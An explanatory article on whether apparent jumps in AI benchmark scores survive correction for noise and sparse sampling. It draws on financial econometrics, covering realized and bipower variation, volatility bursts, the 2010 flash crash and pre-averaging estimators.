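# Do sudden jumps in AI benchmark scores survive correction for noise and sparse sampling? A comparison with jumps in financial prices

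## What counts as a jump in a price or in an AI capability curve?

A jump is an instantaneous change in a quantity from one value to another, without taking the values in between. A fast but continuous move passes through every value on the way, but it can look like a jump. Economists have tried to tell the two apart in share and currency prices since the 1960s. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem, because scores on AI tests sometimes leap from one model to the next and nobody measures what happens in between.

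Studies that sampled prices every five minutes or every day typically attributed about a tenth of price variation to jumps. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) used individual trades, corrected for noise, and attributed only about 1% to jumps. Whether jumps in AI scores "survive" a similar correction therefore has to mean how much of them remains afterwards, which may be very little.

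### Drift, diffusion and jumps

The usual model of a price with jumps in it is the jump-diffusion. Christensen and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the price, $X$. Over a very short stretch of time $dt$, the model has $X$ change by

$$dX_t = a_t\,dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t + J_t\,dN_t$$

The first term is the drift, a slow tendency to rise or fall at rate $a$. The second is the diffusion, where $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement, and the volatility $\sigma$ sets how large the price's random movements are at each moment. Volatility can rise sharply for a few minutes and then subside. The last term represents the jumps. $N$ counts the jumps so far, so $dN_t$ is one at the moment of a jump and zero otherwise, and $J_t$ is the size of the jump.

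The last term differs from the others in how it behaves over short intervals. Diffusion typically moves a share with a volatility of 20% a year by about 1.3% in a trading day, 0.14% in five minutes and less than 0.01% in a second. A 1% jump is the same size at every interval, so it is hard to tell from ordinary movements in daily data but is more than a hundred times the usual move in one-second data. Finer data therefore make real jumps easier to recognise, and they also show when an apparent jump was only a fast move. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies plunged and recovered within the hour. The five-minute prices appear to contain several very large jumps, which are statistically significant in a standard test. Christensen and colleagues found jumps hard to find in the trade-by-trade record, and they call such an episode a burst of volatility.

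Traders care whether a price jumps or moves continuously because a jump gives them no chance to trade at the levels in between. Someone who has sold an option, a contract whose value depends on a share price, can offset much of the risk by buying and selling the share as its price moves, but can't do so during a jump. Jumps therefore call for different option prices, and they change how investors manage risk and divide up their money. However, Christensen and colleagues point out that a trader who looks at the market once an hour can lose money in a burst of volatility much as if the price had jumped, even though it moved continuously.

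Some price jumps are real. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2026), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, applied a noise-resistant test to 50 US stocks and found a jump in more than 90% of the after-hours sessions in which a company announced its earnings, compared with 3.67% of those without an announcement. The news arrived all at once, and the price moved with it. The release of an AI model also delivers news all at once, but the model took months to build, so public knowledge of what AI can do can jump without a jump in the capability itself.

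### Benchmarks and the two curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A single benchmark covers a limited range of ability, and one that is hard enough for this year's models may have been too hard to measure much about those of three years ago. Researchers therefore also combine many benchmarks to estimate a latent ability, an unbounded number that would account for a model's results on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such method. The research group Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

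Benchmark scores can be plotted as two different curves, and arguments about jumps often switch between them. The first plots score against the size of a model or the computation used to train it. Claims about "emergent abilities", which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, refer to this curve. The second plots the best score so far against release date. It depends on budgets, new training methods and the timing of product launches as well as model size.

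Whether a rise in AI capability counts as a jump can depend on what it is plotted against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safety planning, assumes what it calls approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities should improve fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. It makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could surge, and progress could jump when plotted by date while continuing on its earlier trend when plotted against effort.

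When capability is plotted by date, the best available score stays flat between record-setting releases and steps up on release day. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a daily series built this way, which carries the last record forward until a new model beats it. Every improvement in such a series is a jump by construction. The series fairly describes what the public can use on a given day, but its jumps are no evidence that the underlying ability moves in steps. (Epoch AI repeated its analysis with straight lines between the records, and its main conclusions held.) The dates are also approximate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common ways to measure when a model has become dangerous, would prefer the date on which a company first had the model internally, but it uses the release date because companies do not always publish the earlier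 one. If a company holds a model for months before releasing it, steady progress can appear as a step.

Surprise at a large gain in a benchmark score is weak evidence of a jump. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024 on a reasoning test, and then reached 87.5%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the record rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. These gains surprised many people, but the same work describes forecasting contests in which people repeatedly underestimated progress, and a steep continuous trend would produce that just as well.

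Forecasters also tend to use a looser definition than economists do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running search for precedents in the history of technology, measures a "discontinuity" by how many years of progress arrive ahead of the past trend. In its worked example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention has now taken it to 800, which is a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The change need not be instantaneous, and the result depends on the trend one chooses to extend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years between 1637 and 1876 if the past trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic.

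AI Impacts found that, across 38 trends, an average of 14% of all progress came from large discontinuities clearly outside the earlier trend. This figure resembles the economists' share of variation due to jumps, but the two are only loosely comparable, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities and because a share of progress differs from a share of squared price movements. The record of the best AI models is noisy, short and sparse. A later AI Impacts summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that each of these traits makes a departure from trend less surprising.

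### The analogy with prices

The comparison between the two fields depends on three pairings. It is an analogy to be tested, and a method that works in the left-hand column may fail in the right-hand one.

| In a market | In AI |
|---|---|
| Underlying price | A model's underlying ability |
| A trade | A model release, or one run of a test |
| Microstructure noise: the gap between recorded and underlying price, from bid-ask spreads, rounding and the like | Evaluation noise: variation in a score that does not reflect a difference in ability |

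The comparison between benchmark scores and prices is easiest to defend for noise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model's performance depends heavily on which test examples are used and how the prompt is worded. A recorded price similarly depends on whether the last trader was buying or selling.

The comparison in the middle row is weaker. Each trade gives a noisy reading at a new moment. In AI, testing the same model again gives a second noisy reading of the same ability, and only a new model gives a reading at a new date. New models are also much rarer than trades. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. In the data that Christensen and colleagues used, one fund tracking the S&P 500 averaged about 114,000 trades a day.

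The analogy also combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that noise creates false jumps. A model that gets a lucky set of questions can score well above the trend, and readers mistake this for a breakthrough. More questions and repeated runs would fix this. The second is that gaps between observations create false jumps, because ability that rises steadily between measurements looks like a leap at the next score. Retesting the models on either side of the gap doesn't help; someone has to find or build a model that lies between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relays this warning for plots of capability against scale, where five models spread over many powers of ten can make a smooth rise look abrupt.

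Using every trade closes the gaps in price data but lets in noise, so researchers had settled on five-minute prices, which keep out most of the noise but leave gaps. Christensen and colleagues trace the false jumps in five-minute data mainly to these gaps, which hid bursts of volatility. In the earnings study, they show that the noise typical of after-hours trading also causes a conventional test to report jumps that never happened and miss others that did. Correcting AI scores could therefore, in principle, uncover a jump as well as remove one.

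### Why forecasters care

A real jump gives less warning than a fast trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If a dangerous skill lies ten points above the current best, the faster trend leaves between eight and nine months to prepare. A forecaster who wrongly assumes the older, slower rate would expect twenty months, but the error grows by two points every quarter, so the forecaster can notice it. If the score instead jumped ten points at once, there would be no time to notice or prepare.

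Google DeepMind's planning depends on having that time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes building tests and safeguards for the capabilities that current trends put within reach, not for arbitrarily powerful systems. This plan can tolerate sudden gains if they are fairly small, rare and confined to narrow skills. Otherwise the safety margins have to widen, and at some point they become impractical. Detecting a break in trend may also come to have direct consequences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the three main AI companies have safety thresholds that refer to an acceleration of AI progress. It suggests fitting a trend to benchmark scores and checking whether a new model breaks it. Under such a rule, one noisy score could trigger expensive security measures unnecessarily.

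Smooth progress can still be dangerous, though. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of chess programs, which improved gradually but suddenly gained the ability people cared about, beating the best human. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. Anyone who had followed the ratings could at least have seen the gap between the programs and the best human narrowing.

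### Has anyone applied the price methods to AI?

No one seems to have applied jump estimators from finance to AI scores. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, named discontinuous progress as a particular challenge for modelling AI and invited work on it. The obvious tool to borrow is pre-averaging, which averages neighbouring noisy prices before measuring changes, so that most of the noise cancels. But a search of the preprint server arXiv for jump estimators of this kind applied to AI scores found only work on prices and high-frequency statistics, such as *Adaptive Test for Jump* (2026). A second search, for jump-diffusion models of AI progress, found none. Two searches can miss papers, so this is weak evidence that no such work exists.

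The closest attempts to test AI capability for jumps use other methods. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) looks for acceleration in long-running benchmarks by estimating the derivatives of the score over time, a method that detects curvature and needs a fairly smooth series. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted later results. One candidate uses separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning, which allows both a level shift (a one-off step) and a trend break (a lasting change of slope). This is the closest to a jump test, and it can show that a step improves the forecasts. It cannot show that the step was instantaneous, because the records are weeks or months apart.

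## How do infrequent observations make a fast move look like a jump?

The standard estimators of price jumps compare two ways of adding up a day's price changes. A jump counts in full in the first total but adds almost nothing to the second, so the difference between them measures the jumps. This works when the observations are close together, but when they are far apart, a short period of fast but continuous price movement also makes the totals differ, and the estimator falsely detects a jump.

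### Squared returns and neighbouring products

Treat one trading day as the unit of time and record the logarithm of the price, $X$, at $N$ equal steps. The return over step $i$ is $r_i = X_{i/N} - X_{(i-1)/N}$. Quadratic variation is the limit of the sum of squared returns as the steps shrink to nothing:

$$[X] = \lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2 = \int_0^1 \sigma_s^2\,ds + \sum_k J_k^2$$

The integral is the integrated variance, which comes from the diffusion. The second sum adds up the day's squared jumps. Drift contributes almost nothing when $N$ is large, because it moves the price by an amount proportional to $1/N$ in each step. The square of each move is proportional to $1/N^2$, so the total over $N$ steps is proportional to $1/N$.

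In practice economists have a finite number of returns, and they use the same sum without the limit. This is realized variance:

$$RV = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2$$

RV approaches quadratic variation as $N$ grows, but it lumps the two parts together. A day with an RV of 2 may have had a jump or may just have been volatile. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard (2003), in *Power and bipower variation with stochastic volatility and jumps*, found a way to separate the parts without assuming a particular model of volatility. They multiplied each absolute return by its neighbour instead of by itself. With two scaling factors, this gives bipower variation:

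$$BV = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}\,\Big(|r_1 r_2| + |r_2 r_3| + \dots + |r_{N-1} r_N|\Big)$$

Christensen (2016), in *High Frequency Data Econometrics*, explains both factors. The average absolute value of a normally distributed return is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, of its standard deviation. The product of two such absolute values therefore averages $2/\pi$ of the variance, and multiplying by $\pi/2$ recovers the variance. The other factor adjusts for the fact that $N$ returns form only $N-1$ neighbouring pairs.

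Take again the share with a volatility of 20% a year and a jump of 1%. Measured in squared percentage points, the jump adds 1 to RV at any sampling interval. In BV it appears in two products, each time multiplied by an ordinary return. With five-minute data the ordinary return is around 0.14%, and the two products come to about 0.36. With one-second data they come to about 0.02. As the steps get shorter the neighbours shrink towards zero and the jump drops out of BV, provided that jumps are rare enough not to fall in adjacent steps. That leaves

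$$RV - BV \;\to\; \sum_k J_k^2, \qquad \widehat{JV} = 1 - \frac{BV}{RV}$$

where $\widehat{JV}$ is the estimated share of quadratic variation that comes from jumps.

Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard tested the method on simulated prices with large, rare jumps and an average daily variance of 0.5. The estimate of the squared jumps was usually within about 0.18 of the true value with 12 returns a day, and within about 0.04 with 288 (five-minute data around the clock). Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, even with 12 returns. But volatility in these simulations changed slowly, with a correlation of 0.99 from one day to the next, so neighbouring returns nearly always had the same volatility. The simulations therefore could not show what happens when volatility surges for a few minutes.

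### A volatility burst with no jump in it

Take an eight-hour trading day in which volatility triples for fifteen minutes, or 1/32 of the day, and then returns to normal. The price moves continuously throughout, so the true JV is zero. Suppose someone records the price every fifteen minutes, and the burst exactly fills one of the 32 intervals. Let the variance of an ordinary fifteen-minute return be one unit. The return during the burst has three times the standard deviation and so nine units of variance. The expected RV is

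$$31 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 40$$

For BV, the factor $\pi/2$ cancels the $2/\pi$, so each scaled product is expected to equal the product of the two standard deviations. There are 31 neighbouring pairs. Two of them match the burst with a calm neighbour and contribute $3 \times 1$ each, and the other 29 contribute $1 \times 1$:

$$\frac{32}{31}\,(29 \times 1 + 2 \times 3) = \frac{32}{31}\times 35 \approx 36.1$$

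The estimated JV, using these expected values, is $1 - 36.1/40$, or about 9.7%. None of it is real.

Now record the same price every 90 seconds, which gives 320 returns, ten of them in the burst. The unit is now the variance of an ordinary 90-second return. The expected RV is $310 \times 1 + 10 \times 9 = 400$. Of the 319 pairs, 308 lie wholly in calm trading, two straddle an edge of the burst and nine lie inside it:

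$$\frac{320}{319}\,(308 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 + 9 \times 9) = \frac{320}{319}\times 395 \approx 396.2$$

The false JV has fallen to about 0.9%. Each violent return inside the burst now has a violent neighbour, so the product captures the full variance there, and BV falls short only at the two edges. An identity in Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard's proof gives the exact shortfall as half the squared change in volatility from one interval to the next, plus a small amount at the ends of the day that the factor $N/(N-1)$ roughly restores. Each move between one and three adds $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 = 2$ units to the shortfall, so the burst adds four units at either sampling interval, while the total rises from 40 to 400. If the intervals fit the burst exactly, the false JV is $3/(N-1)$.

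A real jump behaves in the opposite way. Replace the burst with a single jump 2.8 times the size of an ordinary fifteen-minute move. Expected RV is again 40, and the true JV is 20%. The same arithmetic gives these estimates, for prices without noise:

| Returns in the day | Estimated JV, volatility burst (truth: 0%) | Estimated JV, real jump (truth: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (every 15 minutes) | 9.7% | 6.9% |
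| 96 (every 5 minutes) | 3.2% | 11.3% |
| 320 (every 90 seconds) | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| 3,200 (every 9 seconds) | 0.1% | 18.3% |

With fifteen-minute data, the estimated jump component is larger for the fast move than for the real jump, because BV multiplies the sizes of neighbouring returns and so includes much of the real jump. The real jump gets the larger estimate only with finer data.

The false JV is high in this example partly because the burst falls within a single fifteen-minute interval. If the burst were split equally between two intervals, each large return would be next to another large one, and the false JV would be only 3.3%. The error also doesn't keep growing as the gaps between observations get longer. With hourly returns, the false JV is again about 3.3%, because 45 minutes of ordinary trading dilute the burst. In this example, the error is greatest when the gap is about as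 long as the burst.

A false jump share of 9.7% would not stand out on a single day, because the difference between RV and BV in the 32-return example is only about half a standard error by the sampling-error formula that Christensen gives. But studies of jump variation average over years of trading, and averaging a thousand such days reduces the random error about thirtyfold without reducing the bias.

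### The bias formula

Christensen and colleagues derived the bias for volatility that moves about continuously, not just for one artificial burst. Without noise, the average error in BV is

$$\mathrm{E}[BV - IV] \approx -\frac{1}{12N}\int_0^1 \mathrm{E}\big[(v_s/\sigma_s)^2\big]\,ds$$

where $IV$ is the integrated variance and $v$ is the volatility of volatility, a measure of how sharply the variance $\sigma^2$ itself moves. The minus sign means that BV comes out too low on average, which makes the estimated JV too high. Doubling the number of observations halves the bias, while doubling $v$ makes it four times as large. If volatility never changed, $v$ would be zero and so would this bias, however coarse the data.

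The formula holds for large $N$ and for an average over many days. On a particular day, the error also depends on whether the variance at the open and close was above or below the day's average, and BV can be too high. The derivation assumes that the variance moves independently of the price and has no jumps of its own. The tripling in the worked example breaks the last assumption, but the false JV still shrinks almost exactly in proportion to $1/N$.

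The same burst appears in Christensen and colleagues' simulation. They generated 10,000 continuous price paths for a share starting at $50, with volatility of 40% a year that tripled for 1/32 of the day. They computed RV and BV at a range of sampling frequencies. The average estimated JV was positive at low frequencies, although the true value was zero, and the estimate rose as the data became coarser. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, as a bias proportional to $1/N$ would produce. They also added noise and rounded the prices to the nearest cent, which made the ordinary RV and BV useless at the highest frequencies.

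Real share prices showed a similar pattern, with a larger estimated JV when prices were sampled less often. This is good evidence that bursts could account for the jumps in older studies, but it can't prove that they did, because many mixtures of bursts and small jumps might produce a similar pattern. Trade records of particular episodes are a more direct test.

### The flash crash and the yen

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, S&P 500 futures fell 5% within four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official inquiry. Nearly all of that fall can occur between two observations taken five minutes apart. The recorded return would then be about 35 times the usual five-minute move of a share with an annual volatility of 20%, so it is unsurprising that the standard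 test on five-minute data indicates jumps.

*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes the exchange's records of how the price reached its low. Duffy gave the testimony to a committee of the US Congress as executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures market. For most of that hour, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was 0.25 index points, the smallest possible. Then the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Near the end, an automatic order to sell 150 contracts took the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25. This set off another such order, which took it to 1,056. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds. The market reopened at 1,056.75, almost exactly where it had stopped, so the pause did not hide a jump. The price then climbed more than 40 points in the next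 three minutes.

Even in trade-by-trade data, therefore, prices are continuous only in a relative sense, because a recorded price always moves in steps. A step of 3.75 points is fifteen times the smallest possible step, but in a fall of 5% it moved the price by only about a third of one per cent, far too little to account for the jumps in the five-minute data.

Two more cases involve the yen in March 2011. After the earthquake of 11 March, investors expected Japanese companies to bring money home, and the yen rose. It reached a record high against the dollar on 16 March, in thin trading after the New York close. The next evening, New York time, the finance ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) rich countries announced that their authorities would sell yen together. The yen immediately fell from 79.20 to about 81.50 per dollar, or nearly 3%, as McNeil (2011) reports in *Treasury and Federal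 Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*. Both moves look like very large jumps in five-minute data, but Christensen and colleagues again found rapid trading at intermediate prices in the trade-by-trade record. The second case is more surprising, because an official announcement is the sort of news that ought to make a price jump.

When nobody has checked more frequent observations, we can't tell whether a fast move was a jump or a steep climb. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard gave the example of 15 January 1988, when the dollar rose nearly 2% against the German mark in five minutes after the release of better US trade figures. They suggested that one might view this as a jump. They also quoted the next day's *Financial Times*, which reported a surge "within 10 minutes" of the release, a description that fits a steep climb as well as it fits a jump.

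These famous episodes might be unusual, so Christensen and colleagues also examined every jump that a standard test found in their five-minute data. For each one, they measured the largest price gap between consecutive trades within the same five minutes. If the jumps were real, the two should have been about the same size. For the 30 large US companies in the Dow Jones index, the five-minute jumps averaged 1.11% and the largest gaps averaged 0.08%. A few gaps were substantial, including one of 5.39% in the shares of the insurer Travelers, so infrequent observations do not explain every jump.

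### Bursts of volatility or short trends?

The moves that filled the gaps may be better described as bursts of drift, or trend, than as bursts of volatility. Higher volatility makes a price swing more widely in both directions, whereas prices in a flash crash fall steadily and then recover. In *The drift burst hypothesis*, Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020) therefore proposed that drift, which most of the literature ignores over short periods, can briefly become large enough to dominate. In their model, volatility has to surge along with the drift, because otherwise traders could make almost riskless profits. A test on several years of futures prices found more than a thousand drift bursts, or about one a week, and prices partly reversed after roughly two thirds of them. The flash crash was a highly significant case.

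The later paper *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) includes an example of a price crash that fits this account. The total fall was large, but the individual high-frequency returns were mostly small and in line with the rest of the day's volatility. They added up to a large fall because so many of them were negative.

With coarse data, a short trend is even harder than a volatility burst to tell from a jump. Suppose the price slides steadily within one fifteen-minute interval by the same amount as the jump in the table above. The fifteen-minute returns are then identical to those in the jump case, so no estimator that uses only those returns can distinguish the two. The two can be distinguished at 90 seconds, because the slide is then spread over ten returns and the estimated JV is close to zero. RV also falls by almost a fifth,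 because drift's contribution to it shrinks toward zero as sampling becomes more frequent. With a volatility burst, expected RV is the same at every frequency and only BV changes. The remedy in both cases is to observe the price more often.

### Jumps for one observer and not for another

A continuous price move can seem like a jump to a trader who checks the price infrequently. Christensen and colleagues describe an options trader who looks at the market once an hour and experiences a collapse as a jump. They contrast this trader with an automated program that follows every trade and can adjust its hedge throughout the same collapse.

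The difference in cost can be very large, because an option seller's hedging loss over an interval is roughly proportional to the square of the price move since the last adjustment. A fall of 5% in one step gives a square of 25, while the same fall in fifty steps of 0.1%, with an adjustment after each, gives fifty squares of 0.01, which add up to 0.5. The losses of a trader who adjusts hourly therefore depend on the realized variance of hourly prices, and it makes little difference to them whether the price moved continuously within the hour. Christensen and colleagues accept that models with jumps remain useful for such traders.

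A fast move that looks continuous in a record of every trade can still act as a jump for someone selling a very large holding. Finding buyers takes time, and the price may have moved a long way before the sale is complete. During the yen's surge on 16 March 2011, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally one or two hundredths of a yen, at times exceeded a full yen, and there were very few offers to trade as much as $50 million at once. The price passed through the intermediate values, but a large trader could not have dealt at most of them. For this reason, Christensen and colleagues call price continuity "a rather narrow concept" and suggest that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, may be a better measure of the state of a market.

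## What does noise do to a jump estimate, and how does pre-averaging remove it?

More frequent observations reduce the false jumps caused by gaps, but they add noise. Between one trade and the next, a share's underlying price may move by a fraction of a cent, while the bid-ask spread moves the recorded price by a whole cent. Shorter intervals shrink the underlying movement but not the movement caused by the spread.

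Some kinds of noise create false jumps and others hide real ones, so a low jump estimate from raw trades would not show that jumps are rare.

### Noise in the recorded price

Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded log price $Y$ as the sum of three parts:

$$Y_{i/N} = X_{i/N} + u_{i/N} + O_{i/N}$$

$X$ is the underlying price. The microstructure noise $u$ is a new random error at each trade, with mean zero and variance $\omega^2$. The last term, $O$, is zero except at a few outliers, where the recorded price is far from the market price. Misprints, misplaced decimal points and late reports of large trades produce outliers. In one morning's trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500, Christensen and colleagues marked five clear outliers, four of which were trades of at least 100,000 shares, which qualify for delayed reporting.

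Each observed return contains the noise from two prices:

$$y_i = Y_{i/N} - Y_{(i-1)/N} = r_i + u_{i/N} - u_{(i-1)/N}$$

(leaving outliers aside). The noise in a return therefore has variance $2\omega^2$, however short the interval. Adding up $N$ squared returns on a day without jumps gives

$$\mathrm{E}[RV] = IV + 2N\omega^2$$

The integrated variance $IV$ does not depend on the sampling frequency, but the second term grows with the number of observations. Zhang, Mykland and Ait-Sahalia (2005), in *A Tale of Two Time Scales*, used similar reasoning to explain why the usual volatility estimator fails at the highest frequencies.

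Christensen and colleagues measure noise by the noise ratio, $\gamma = \sqrt{N\omega^2/IV}$. In their simulations they set it to 0.5, with 40,000 trades a day, to represent the shares and currencies they study. At that ratio $N\omega^2$ is a quarter of $IV$. Noise adds twice that amount to RV, making RV 1.5 times $IV$. With ten times as many trades and the same noise in each, RV would be six times $IV$.

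### False jumps and hidden jumps

BV also grows with noise, so the effect on the estimated jump share depends on which of the two grows faster. Suppose first that the noise follows a normal distribution and is so large that the underlying price hardly matters. A trade recorded too high makes one return too high and the next too low. Neighbouring returns then have a correlation of $-1/2$, and large ones tend to come in pairs. BV multiplies neighbours, so it rises by more than RV. For two normal variables with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the average product of their absolute values is $(2/\pi)(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho)$ times the variance. Putting in $\rho=-1/2$ gives

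$$\frac{BV}{RV} \to \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}+\frac{\pi}{12} \approx 1.128$$

The estimated JV is then about $-12.8\%$, an impossible value for a share of variation.

The table below shows how the estimate changes when only the number of observations varies. Normal noise stays at the level that gives a noise ratio of 0.5 with 40,000 trades. The last column adds one real jump that makes up 20% of quadratic variation.

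| Observations in the day | RV without a jump, as a multiple of $IV$ | Estimated JV, no jump | Estimated JV, real jump (truth: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.001 | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| 400 | 1.005 | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| 4,000 | 1.05 | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| 40,000 | 1.5 | −1.4% | 12.7% |
| 400,000 | 6 | −8.8% | −4.5% |

At first, finer sampling brings the estimate of the real jump closer to its true value, as it would without noise. Beyond a few thousand observations, the noise outweighs the jump, and the estimate eventually turns negative.

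Huang and Tauchen (2005), in *The Relative Contribution of Jumps to Total Price Variance*, also found, using theory and simulations, that noise biases the tests against detecting jumps. They found that a simple lag corrects the bias. If BV multiplies each return by the one two steps away, the two returns share no noise and the correlation disappears. In the 40,000-trade example, this restores the right value for the squared jump, but RV still includes the noise, so the jump's share is estimated at about 14% instead of 20%.

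Other kinds of noise bias the estimate upward instead. When the noise has very heavy tails, so that it is zero at most trades and occasionally large, and it dominates the returns, BV is only $\pi/4$ of RV. The estimated JV is then about $+21\%$ even with no jump in the price. Bid-ask bounce can have the same effect without heavy tails. If each trade is equally likely to occur at the buying or the selling price, and nothing else moves the recorded price, half of all returns are zero. Each zero return makes both of the products it appears in zero, so BV again falls to $\pi/4$ of RV.

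A single outlier also looks partly like a jump. If one recorded price is wrong by an amount $S$ and the next is right, the two returns are $+S$ and $-S$. They add $2S^2$ to RV and about $1.57S^2$ to BV. A real jump of about two-thirds of $S$ would leave the same difference, $0.43S^2$. The lag that removes the bias from normal noise makes this problem worse, because BV no longer multiplies the two bad returns together, so nearly all of the $2S^2$ counts as jump variation.

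Tests for individual jumps have the same weakness. A common one compares each return with recent volatility. Christensen and colleagues note that, on raw trades, its result depends on the distribution of the noise and not on whether the price jumped. The test has little power when the noise is close to normal and detects too many jumps when the noise has heavier tails. They tried it on their own trade records and called its behaviour "very erratic".

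Noise makes another test fail completely. *Testing for jumps in noisy high frequency data* (Aït-Sahalia, Jacod and Li, 2012) starts from a test that adds up a high power of the returns, typically the fourth, at two sampling intervals and divides the sum for the longer interval by the sum for the shorter. When the longer interval is twice the shorter, the ratio without noise approaches 1 if the price has jumped, because the jumps dominate both sums, and 2 if it hasn't. Noise is equally large at both intervals, but the longer one has half as many returns, so with noise the ratio approaches one half whether or not the price has jumped. Pre-averaging the prices gives the ratio different limits with and without jumps again.

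### Pre-averaging step by step

Pre-averaging relies on the difference between noise, which changes sign from trade to trade, and the underlying price, which moves little over a few trades. An average of neighbouring prices therefore cancels most of the noise and keeps most of the price. The method starts with a window of $K$ consecutive prices, where $K$ is even and

$$K = \theta\sqrt{N}$$

The user chooses the constant $\theta$. Podolskij and Vetter (2009) describe the balance behind the square root in *Estimation of volatility functionals in the simultaneous presence of microstructure noise and jumps*. Averaging $K$ prices leaves noise with a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, while the underlying price moves over the window by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{K/N}$. When $K$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, both shrink at the same rate. If $K$ grew more slowly, noise would eventually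 dominate, and if it grew faster, the day would contain fewer windows than necessary.

The next step is to split the window in two, average the prices in each half and take half the difference between the averages:

$$\bar r_i = \tfrac12\,\big(A_i^{\text{later}} - A_i^{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

Here the window starts at trade $i$, and each average $A$ covers $K/2$ log prices. The window then moves forward one trade for the next calculation, so successive windows overlap almost completely.

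Overlapping windows give every jump the same total weight, except near the ends of the day, because each jump passes through every position in the window as the window slides. Podolskij and Vetter originally cut the day into separate blocks, so the weight of a jump in their version of realized variance depended on where in a block it fell.

The pre-averaged returns then take the place of ordinary returns in RV and BV:

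$$RV^* = \frac{N}{N-K+2}\cdot\frac{1}{K\psi_K}\sum_{i=0}^{N-K+1}\bar r_i^{\,2} \;-\; \frac{\hat\omega^2}{\theta^2\psi_K}$$

$$BV^* = \frac{N}{N-2K+2}\cdot\frac{1}{K\psi_K}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{N-2K+1}|\bar r_i|\,|\bar r_{i+K}| \;-\; \frac{\hat\omega^2}{\theta^2\psi_K}$$

Here $\psi_K = (1+2/K^2)/12$. Averaging shrinks the movements of the underlying price as well as the noise, and dividing by $K\psi_K$ restores the price movements to their original scale. The first fraction in each formula allows for the incomplete windows at the end of the day. As *Inference from high-frequency data* (2026) explains, neighbouring pre-averaged returns are correlated because their windows share most of their prices, and a distance of $K$ between returns removes this correlation. BV* therefore multiplies returns a full window apart. The estimated jump share is $1-BV^*/RV^*$.

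The last term in each formula subtracts the small amount of noise that survives the averaging, using an estimate of the noise variance:

$$\hat\omega^2 = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} y_i\,y_{i-1}$$

An error in the price shared by two neighbouring returns shifts them in opposite directions. Their product therefore averages $-\omega^2$, and reversing the sign gives the noise variance. Podolskij and Vetter instead divide RV by $2N$. This works when $N is large enough that noise makes up nearly all of RV. With 40,000 trades and a noise ratio of 0.5, however, it gives three times the true value, because most of RV still comes from the underlying price.

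An error in this estimate hardly affects the measurement of jumps, because the correction is the same in RV* and BV* and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The correction is also usually small. In their study of after-hours earnings announcements, Christensen and colleagues found that it was an order of magnitude smaller than the uncorrected estimate.

### An example with 40,000 trades

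Suppose a share trades 40,000 times in a six-and-a-half-hour day, or about once every 0.6 seconds, and has a noise ratio of 0.5. With $\theta=1$, the window is 200 trades, or about two minutes. If the variance of the underlying price's move from one trade to the next is one unit, the noise in a single price has a variance of 0.25, and the noise in a raw return has a variance of 0.5, half that of the underlying move.

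In a pre-averaged return, the noise is the sum of 200 independent errors, each divided by 200, so its variance is $0.25/200 = 0.00125$. The underlying price contributes a variance of $K\psi_K$, or about 16.7. Pre-averaging therefore reduces the noise variance from 50% of the price variance to 0.0075%.

The obvious alternative is to use only the price of every 200th trade. That gives a signal variance of 200 and a noise variance of 0.5, so the noise variance is 0.25% of the signal variance. This ratio is small, but it is over thirty times the ratio after pre-averaging.

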